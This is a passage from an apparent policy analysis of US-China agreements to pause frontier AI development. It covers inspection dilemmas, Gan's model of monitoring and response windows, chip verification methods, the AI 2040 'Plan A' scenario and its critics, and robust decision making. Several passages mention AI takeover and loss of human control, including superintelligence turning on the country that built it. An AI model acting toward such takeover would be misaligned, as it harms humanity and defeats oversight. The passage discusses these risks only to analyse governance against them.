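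Barrett accepts that conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. Ozone loss harmed every country, the replacement chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. A country that gives up advanced AI has no cheap replacement for it. But a few suppliers make the most advanced chips, so members of an AI agreement would have something valuable to withhold from outsiders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if breaking the rules left developers worse off than following them, careful developers would have a competitive advantage over reckless ones.

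### Why inspections can reveal too much

A trade ban can punish cheating only if someone detects it. Measuring a banned chemical in a shipment reveals little else, but inspecting a weapons factory may show an enemy how to destroy it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this risk is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms.

In their model, one state might arm and another wants to stop it. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, while revealing so little else that the monitoring state wouldn't do better by attacking or building up its own forces with what it learned. Suppose inspections have to catch at least 60 per cent of attempts to cheat. If the inspected state can safely accept inspections that catch up to 80 per cent, the two sides can agree on any rate between 60 and 80. If it can safely accept only up to 40 per cent,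 no level of inspection works.

Without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating is. The inspected state could let inspectors see everything. A state that cheated would be in the same position as if there had never been a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming until the cheating began.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not be sure that the programmes had ended, and invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them to make sure that Germany stayed weak. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could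 count them without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

Coe and Vaynman find that the conflict is worst when the banned activity is small, quick to start, similar to civilian work or located beside other secrets. AI has most of these features. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or plan a military operation, and a data centre may hold trade secrets worth billions of dollars. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma in which states want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. An inspector who counts chips learns much less than one who reads the code running on them, so what an agreement limits also determines how much a country has to reveal.

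### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Even reliable inspections are useless if their findings come too late to act on. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how long a country would have to act and how that time changes during a pause. The paper was written to test proposals such as Plan A, a suggested pause by the United States and China. Gan considers a leader and a follower, six months behind, that both stop improving their AI when it can automate machine learning engineering but doesn't yet surpass human scientists in every field.

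If the follower secretly continues, it progresses in two ways. It does its own research, at speed a, and it learns from what the leader has already discovered. Learning closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month, so the follower's speed is

a + δG

As the gap closes, there is less left to learn, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own slower research. If a stays constant, the follower draws level with a halted leader after

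T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

months, where u is the ratio of learning to own research at the start. With δ at 0.13 and u at 3.9, T is about 12 months, twice the original lead. A ratio of 3.9 means that about 80 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from learning. Gan's full model lets research speed up as compute and AI improve, and there the share is 81 per cent.

Nobody has measured that share. Gan based the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and then calculated how much learning they imply. With the same catch-up time, the simpler formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

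A leader that pauses alone can therefore stop for at most 12 months before the follower passes it. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and both can continue their safety research. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if the countries race, 27 per cent if they pause together for 12 months, and 7 per cent if they pause together for 24 months. These figures assume that the leader's risk at full speed is 75 per cent and that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps through a defensive measure. If the follower's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79 per cent.

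### What each country gains by cheating

To find out whether the two countries would keep to the pause, Gan gives each the same payoffs. Surviving is worth 1 and full control of the strategic advantages of AI is worth another 4. A country's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by what it would then have, minus its costs:

| Outcome for one country | Risk of catastrophe | Its share of control | Cost | Payoff |
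|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | All | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For example, if both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0.

The countries can try to change that by paying for monitoring. Gan measures monitoring by m, the rate at which it exposes a secret programme. If m is 0.05 a month, a programme runs for 20 months on average before anyone finds it. Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m. A country that learns its rival has cheated gets a payoff of 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is believable.

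A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time. If p is the chance of success, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2p + 1.0(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which means that p can be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. The chance of escaping discovery for w months is e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The response window, w, is the time a country has to respond to a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. In the main example, the follower's advance becomes decisive when the follower catches up, so at the start of the pause w is 12 months and m must be at least 0.032.

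But each country gains only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 by cooperating, and won't pay more than that for monitoring. Since 27m can't exceed 1.5, m can be at most 0.056. Putting this maximum into the deterrence condition gives the shortest window for which an agreement can work:

w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

With a shorter window, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth. Barrett's two requirements set the limits on m, which must be high enough to make complying better than cheating and low enough to make joining better than staying out.

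### Why the response window shrinks

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating in the second year begins from the same level of AI as before, but with more compute, so it catches up sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
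|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, no amount of monitoring would both deter cheating and leave the countries better off than if they raced. At month 24, for example, they could still deter cheating, but they would be left with 0.70 each, less than the 1.0 they would get from racing.

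The gap between the two countries' models is the same at month 18 as on the first day, so a government that watched only that gap would not notice that the follower now needs less time to catch up. Inspection rules can become outdated for the same reason. A system that takes ten months to discover cheating is fast enough at the start but too slow by month 12, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

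In Fearon's model of war, a state fights because its rival is about to become stronger. Under the agreement, neither country gets ahead as long as both comply, but each country's ability to break out quickly grows, even if neither intends to use it.

### How to keep an agreement going for longer

Gan varies the terms of the agreement and the inputs one at a time:

| Change | Shortest catch-up time that works (months) | Agreement can hold until |
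|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | Month 10.9 |

In the main example, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader and let inspectors check that it did. In the simulations, this reduces the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoff table, which raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and each country will pay slightly more to prevent it. The agreement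 can then last until month 25.5. It would still last longer if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by no more than 27 per cent.

Cheaper monitoring helps more. At half the cost, both countries can afford twice as much, and the agreement holds through month 31.8, the last point the calculation covers. After that, a cheating follower could not catch up before the leader is due to restart at the end of the planned 36-month pause.

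A country could also shorten its response time by keeping staff and equipment ready to restart. That might look like preparation to cheat, so the agreement would need to specify what each side may keep ready. Better security at the leader's laboratories would also help, by slowing the rate at which the follower learns from the leader. Halving that rate lengthens the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause from 12 to 14.9 months.

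Gan assumes that compute keeps growing. If the agreement also stopped both countries from adding chips, the window would stay the same length throughout the pause. Each government would then have to accept a limit on its data centres as well as on its models, and companies would lose computing power they could have sold.

### A 68 per cent chance of getting away with it

With the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. At the start of the pause, finding a secret programme would take an average of 31 months, more than twice as long as the follower needs to catch up.

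Monitoring with a 32 per cent chance of detecting cheating can still deter a country because it would lose more if caught than it would gain if it succeeded. Success raises its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, a gain of 0.7, while discovery lowers it to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. With a 68 per cent chance of success and a 32 per cent chance of discovery, the expected gain and loss are about equal.

Many governments would want better odds against a rival that miscalculated. Reducing the chance of a successful breakout at the start of the pause to 10 per cent would require an m of 0.19, six times the minimum and more than three times what either country would pay. Even if both countries spent everything they gained from cooperating, a breakout would succeed 51 per cent of the time. An agreement on these terms would therefore rely on both governments calculating as the model assumes. A leader who valued supremacy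 more highly, or felt certain of not being caught, could break the agreement with a good chance of success.

A simpler test produces a similar tolerance for undetected cheating. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set the value of cooperation at 1, and the value of losing or of a catastrophe at 0. Cheating doesn't pay if

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × the cheater's chance of winning < 1

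If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10 per cent, the agreement holds as long as the first country to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, only slightly above even odds. Fast detection would keep the cheater's chance near 50 per cent, because the other side could respond before falling far behind.

Aarne and Petrie also consider chips with built-in rules that block forbidden training. Such chips would make cheating much harder, but a country that found a way round the rules could get far ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Under an agreement that relies on inspections alone, the rival could restart training at once, but both sides would then have large amounts of unrestricted compute for a very fast race.

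### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. The result is sensitive to these payoffs. If a successful breakout had a payoff above about 3.9, rather than 3.2, and nothing else changed, the agreement could not start.

Replacing the payoff table's risks with the simulated ones changes the result even more. A race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower overtake than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If the leader's risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the start,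 but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately. The same mechanism still shortens the window under these changes, but the window is no longer 18.9 months.

The result also depends on what counts as a decisive advance. Gan assumes that a country suffers a strategic loss as soon as its rival overtakes it, even temporarily. In the simulations, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader. But a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the most advanced AI first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. If only the final outcome matters, cheating gives the follower no decisive advantage.

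The leader could cheat too, and the main example fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months for the whole pause. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, and a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as 12 months at full speed would have produced at the start of the pause, the agreement holds only until month 12.4.

The more evenly matched the rivals are, the shorter the period in which an agreement can hold. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to catch up. These rivals could not begin an agreement at the cost in the main example, though they could at half that cost. If the two countries start level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement can work only if a lead must be long to be decisive. If a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement is possible, but if it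 takes 12 months, an agreement can hold until month 12.4. China's models are about seven months behind America's and it has far fewer chips, so it is closer to the follower in Gan's main example than to an equal rival. Large sales of American chips to China would make the two countries more equal and shorten the period in which an agreement could hold.

Even when an agreement passes every test, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt. The calculation therefore shows when cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Gan also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm. If it did, the race could restart even though both countries had complied.

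Gan's model, like most race models, treats each country as one decision-maker, although a government might comply while one of its companies or part of its armed forces did not. Changes of leadership could end an agreement, but they can also help create one. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. Gan also analyzes each review of the agreement separately, leaving out the effect of expecting repeated renewals, which might make both countries more careful.

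The medium-sized country considering a limit on training can learn from this to ask how quickly inspectors would report a violation, how long the other side would need to respond, and whether the rules become stricter as compute grows. It can't learn how many months the large powers would keep to the limit.

### What inspectors can check

Gan's m would have to come from real inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and divided the work into monitoring known chips, tracking newly made ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to be feasible. Inspectors can watch known chips and, if necessary, cut power to a whole site. New chips are traceable because only three companies make the fast memory they need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors.

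Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it uses about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A data centre with 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could disguise a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and keep it secret. Their estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

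A facility of that size could be enough to break the agreement. In Gan's main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. If the leader had 4 million H100-equivalents, that share would be 68,000. The follower could make a lot of progress with a small secret site, because most of that progress would come from learning what the leader already knew.

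| What to check | Main method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of declared chips | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Usable now | Requires access to data centres |
| New chips | Tracking from factory to data centre | Feasible while few firms make them | Theft, and perhaps secret factories later |
| Hidden sites | Satellites, power records, informants | Works mostly for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
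| Large training runs | Rerunning declared work, limiting data links | Partly developed | Secrecy, and training spread over many sites |
| Compute each chip has used | Meters built into the chip | No working prototype | Years of research and replacement |
| Results of model tests | Secure computing that hides the model | Early versions | Tests miss many important properties |

Checking how a country uses its known chips is harder than counting them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which each data centre keeps a record of its work and inspectors rerun a sample. Both countries would have to trust the computers used for the reruns, because those computers would handle secret code and data. A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal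 links but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to answer users' questions in text but too slow for efficient training with other groups.

Software can also infer what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only when the data centre cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a newer method that records raw evidence of what a declared cluster has done, but it can't reveal chips that a country hasn't declared.

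Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Built-in meters, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so an agreement that depended on them could not begin for about six to eight years. Ansari thinks the meters need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves visible traces, the standard nuclear inspectors use. This fits Gan's finding that monitoring can deter without catching every cheat.

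Better algorithms will make an agreement harder to verify. If developers need less compute to build a dangerous model, the agreement has to cover smaller sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to find. Spreading training over many small data centres has the same effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the most advanced models may continue to need large clusters, which inspectors could still find.

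Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about starting soon, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But more access exposes more secrets. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Comparing a buyer's stated use for its chips with its line of business is unobtrusive but not very effective. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer works better but is more intrusive. The paper suggests trying out such methods in export controls before an international agreement depends on them.

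## Testing a policy against many futures

Gan's calculation shows when a pause on AI could hold, given one set of payoffs and one account of how AI research speeds up. A government can't know which assumptions will be right, so it may want a robust policy, which does acceptably well across many different futures even if it is the best in none of them. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) worked through long-term scenarios for the American economy with different mixes of growth, inequality and job losses, and concluded that such policies would be especially valuable.

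An analyst can look for weaknesses in a policy in two complementary ways. The first is to write out in detail a single future in which a government adopts the policy, and see where the story depends on luck or unexplained goodwill. This can expose a missing step that nobody thought to put in a model. The second is to run the policy through a model thousands of times under different assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails, which can cover far more futures than anyone could write out.

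### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, calls the written test "scenario scrutiny". *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, its essay on the method, argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A writer testing a limit on training has to say who proposes it, which legislature passes it, who inspects the first data centre and what happens when a new president dislikes it. At each step, the writer asks whether these people would act that way, given what they want and know.

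The group found a gap in its own plan this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its real-world priorities to match.

The forerunner was *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. It ends either in a race in which people lose control or in a slowdown that leaves a few people with lasting power. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, which is a weaker aim than describing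 the most likely future.

Readers can at least check a detailed forecast against events. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that the *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. In August 2026 the team put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. But *AI 2027* didn't recommend a policy, so its accuracy shows little about whether a proposed treaty would work.

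### Plan A and its timetable

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, tests a recommendation called Plan A. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who led the six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

| Year | What happens in the story |
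|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal, China accepts, and both pause training |
| 2030 | AI research resumes under shared rules |
| 2032 | Real GDP grows by about 50 per cent in one year |
| 2034 | World compute reaches 60 billion H100-equivalents |
| 2035 | AI matches the best human experts in every field, and its capabilities are held there |
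| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move towards superintelligence |

In 2029, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their chips. Within a year, every company with more than about 2,800, which is 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, has declared its chips. Each country sends inspectors to the other's sites until it is confident that no more than about 1 per cent is hidden. Companies can keep running existing models for customers, but both governments fit devices to data centres to check that nobody is training new ones. Most other countries then join.

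When research resumes, it follows four principles. Countries slow down whenever safety requires it. Developers publish almost everything about how they train models but keep customers' conversations private. Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. And the countries make progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, the world would not be in a faster race than the one the deal had stopped.

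The fourth principle addresses the problem, also shown in Gan's model, that growing compute makes cheating quicker. Plan A lets compute grow anyway. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 per cent of the total in 2029, the total is 280 million, and reaching 60 billion by 2034 means doubling about every eight months. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives the reasons. Better algorithms leak to secret projects, whereas inspectors can count and guard chips, and spare compute lets developers use safer but less efficient methods.

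To make the new compute reversible, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada. America couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could destroy the chips before losing them, and China could do the same in Canada. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. In a one-page summary published in September, they mention only self-destruct switches, which would not by themselves require the foreign sites.

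### The economy in the story

AI and robots do about 20 per cent of work, measured by value, in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. Companies pay for permits to run compute and robots, and the government passes most of the money to every American adult. This citizen's dividend is $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. With roughly 270 million adults, the 2035 dividend would total about $270 trillion, eight or nine times what the American economy now produces in a year.

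People outside the United States get an average of $1,200 in the first of those two years and $9,000 in the second, which the authors call a concession to political reality. The deal also leaves 45 per cent of compute and robots to countries other than the United States and China, mainly those with nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories. The medium-sized country considering a limit on training may have none of these, so it would have to bargain for its share before it signed.

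The figures have changed between versions. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gave a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto found the employment rate falling to 17 per cent in 2038. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, has 8 per cent of Americans in work by 2036–37.

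Growth of 50 per cent a year is far above the 18 per cent in Korinek and Suh's AGI economy, and above the 20 to 30 per cent that Growiec and Prettner treat as a long-run ceiling. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called such growth close to science fantasy. The authors say they are confident only that AI would transform the economy and let governments build huge public funds. Counting chips doesn't require 50 per cent growth, but public support for the deal might. If AI took most jobs while the economy grew by 5 per cent a year, voters would have much less reason to accept the deal.

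### The authors' own odds

Lifland compared Plan A with the alternatives in a supplement and stressed that the numbers are rough. The comparison is conditional on the United States attempting each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | No takeover by AI | A great future | Chance it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
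| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

By these numbers, the chance that Plan A happens and leads to a great future is at most about 6 per cent (0.15 × 0.42). The authors recommend it because they think the other plans in the table are worse. They are more sympathetic to Plan S, an indefinite halt, and say it might be better. But they expect it to break down and restart the race with less safety research done. The summary of the Kokotajlo interview gives slightly higher odds of adoption, 5 to 20 per cent, and Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already revised the estimate.

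Risk would remain after the deal was adopted. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, which is what a constant risk of 7 per cent a year would produce. The same author puts the chance of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at about 20 per cent. A breakdown need not end in catastrophe, since the safety research done by then would still be useful, but the scenario depends on the deal lasting eleven years.

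### Verification work still to do

Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. According to the interview summary, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These are small sums for governments, but money may not be the main obstacle. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, honest reporting, large-scale monitoring and leaks through side channels (such as power use) as not started or not on track.

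Secret projects are another gap. The team's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the scenario's total. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain very uncertain. It also describes American governance as further outside the team's expertise and invites other people to write competing scenarios.

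Publishing research makes a secret project easier to run. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates what would happen under three levels of openness:

| Rule | Progress a secret project could use | Safety-relevant information that outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all research | 38% | 90% |
| Selected auditors report agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Protect algorithms as secrets | 7% | 0% |

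The percentages are one author's guesses, but they clarify the choice. Plan A allows more leakage so that outside experts can find dangerous mistakes. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion instead wanted legal limits on what researchers may tell each other, because a dangerous algorithm that needs little compute could make controlling large data centres useless. An author replied that such limits might have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe.

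### Friedman's objection

Friedman thinks Plan A treats a shared interest as if it were a bargain that both sides would keep. Two governments can fear the same disaster and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the research and who inspects military sites. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In that case there is no bargaining range, meaning no deal that every party prefers to no deal.

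Gan's payoffs, 1 for surviving and another 4 for full control of AI's strategic advantages, can be used to work out when this objection holds. Suppose a deal carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and both countries are optimistic about a race: America expects to end up with 75 per cent of the control, and China expects 50 per cent. Ignoring costs, if both think a race carries a 40 per cent risk, America will accept a deal that gives it at least 42 per cent of the control and China will accept at least 25 per cent, so many divisions would suit both. If both put the risk of a race at 15 per cent, they demand at least 69 and 46 per cent, which add up to more than 100, so no division would suit both. A shared danger can therefore create a bargaining range, but only if both governments believe the danger is large enough to outweigh their optimism about winning.

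Friedman also argues that the story gives each country the other's strengths. An American president quickly redirects private companies and their data centres, although Congress, courts, agencies and states could all obstruct this. China opens its research to foreign auditors, although the Communist Party's system depends on secrecy and discretion. Alexander concedes the point about America, saying that the team made it wise "by narrative fiat" and required only other countries to behave believably. A test for unexplained goodwill has therefore not been applied to the American government, which has to act first.

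The authors have answered similar objections from other critics. One of them replied to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the country falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, so if China caught up, America would want a deal more and China would want one less. Alexander argues that China would agree in the scenario because it is losing and would benefit from an enforced tie. Neither argument explains why the leading country would sign. Kokotajlo offers a reason in the interview: superintelligence might turn on the country that built it, or let a president become a dictator, so many Americans would gain from a deal even if China gained too. His reply is stronger, but it works only if the people in power share those fears, and a president who wanted more power might not.

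*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes a risky breakthrough in 2031, and the president telephones Xi Jinping. They bargain and threaten until Xi gives way. The last resort is to destroy each other's data centres, which might benefit the country that depends less on AI. No instrument can show that AI has become dangerous as clearly as radar can show that missiles are in the air. The author who replied said that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present, and that the team would welcome a better one.

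Since publication, the authors have moved towards their critics on one point, suggesting in August that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from them. This version needs less goodwill from Beijing at the start but more from Congress.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi notes that many objections to the scenario come in opposite pairs, and he takes this as a sign that it is doing something right. This is weak evidence, because people can also attack a bad plan from opposite sides.

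### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for problems where experts can't agree on probabilities. The US Bureau of Reclamation has used it to plan for shortages on the Colorado River. The analyst begins with four lists. For a pause on AI they might be:

- **Policies:** no agreement, light monitoring, heavy monitoring.
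- **Uncertainties:** the cost of monitoring, and how long a country has to respond to cheating.
- **Models:** Gan's agreement test, and ideally a rival to it.
- **Measures of success:** whether the agreement holds, and how well off each country is.

In robust decision making, the analyst then runs every policy through many combinations of the uncertainties and looks for the cases in which it fails, whether or not anyone can say how likely they are. After changing the policy, the analyst runs the cases again. Ordinary simulations often use many runs too, but for a different purpose. RAND, for example, ran a growth model many times with randomly drawn inputs for 2025 to 2045, in one world with AGI and another with only specialised AI tools, to see the range of economic outcomes.

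In Gan's test, an agreement needs a response window of about 3.4 months when the monitoring-cost parameter is 13.5, 6.9 months at 27 and 13.8 months at 54. Pairing those three costs with five possible windows gives 15 cases:

| Actual response window | Cost 13.5 | Cost 27 | Cost 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 6 months | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 9 months | Holds | Holds | Fails |
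| 12 months | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 15 months | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The agreement fails in seven cases. With two uncertainties, an analyst can see the pattern unaided, but with twenty, the analyst needs software to search for simple conditions that pick out the failures. Researchers call this scenario discovery. They judge each set of conditions by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that meet the conditions, and its density, which is the share of cases meeting the conditions that are failures.

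| Description of the danger | Cases | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 6 months or less and cost of 27 or more | 4 | 4 | 100% | 57% |
| Window of 6 months or less | 6 | 5 | 83% | 71% |
| Window of 12 months or less and cost of 27 or more | 8 | 6 | 75% | 86% |
| Window of 12 months or less | 12 | 7 | 58% | 100% |

A minister who used the first description would never get a false warning but would miss three of the seven failures. The last description would flag all seven, but also five cases in which the agreement would have worked. Like the counts of futures in a scenario set, these numbers are not probabilities. Adding windows of 18 and 21 months would lower the share of cases that fail without changing the actual risk.

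### Choosing by regret

Regret is the difference between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Suppose light monitoring is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 12 months, and heavy monitoring is twice as intensive, enough for a window of 6 months. If monitoring is too weak, both countries race and have also wasted what they spent on it. With Gan's payoffs, the regrets are:

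| Policy | Cost 13.5, 12 months | Cost 13.5, 6 months | Cost 27, 12 months | Cost 27, 6 months | Cost 54, 12 months | Cost 54, 6 months | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Light monitoring | 0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| Heavy monitoring | 0.43 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

A government that wanted to minimize its largest regret would refuse to sign, even though an agreement is better in three of the six futures. Both kinds of monitoring do badly when they turn out to be expensive, because the government commits before learning the price.

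That suggests a revision in which the two countries first run a trial at a few sites, at a cost of 0.2 each, and then choose whichever policy suits what they learn. If the trial revealed both the cost of inspections and the response window, the regret would be 0.2 in every future. The trial would remain the most cautious choice as long as it cost each country less than 1.07. A real trial would reveal the cost of inspections more reliably than the response window, which depends on secret research. Even so, the medium-sized country could offer to host a trial long before the large powers were ready for a treaty.

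### How the tests go wrong

Readers may judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, although adding detail can't make a story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, at 0.47 per cent against 0.14, even though its event was more specific. An official who finds Plan A convincing because it is specific enough to name Mongolia may be making the same mistake.

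Readers can also miss a story's assumptions. Plan A assumes that America acts wisely, which readers could easily have missed if Alexander had not mentioned it. The best protection is to have a critic write a version of the story in which the policy fails.

Computer runs can make a policy look more robust than it is when analysts test too narrow a range of values. If the analyst in the example had tried only windows of 9 to 15 months and costs of 13.5 and 27, the agreement would have held in all six cases. Analysts should widen the ranges until the policy fails, and can then ask whether the values at which it fails are plausible.

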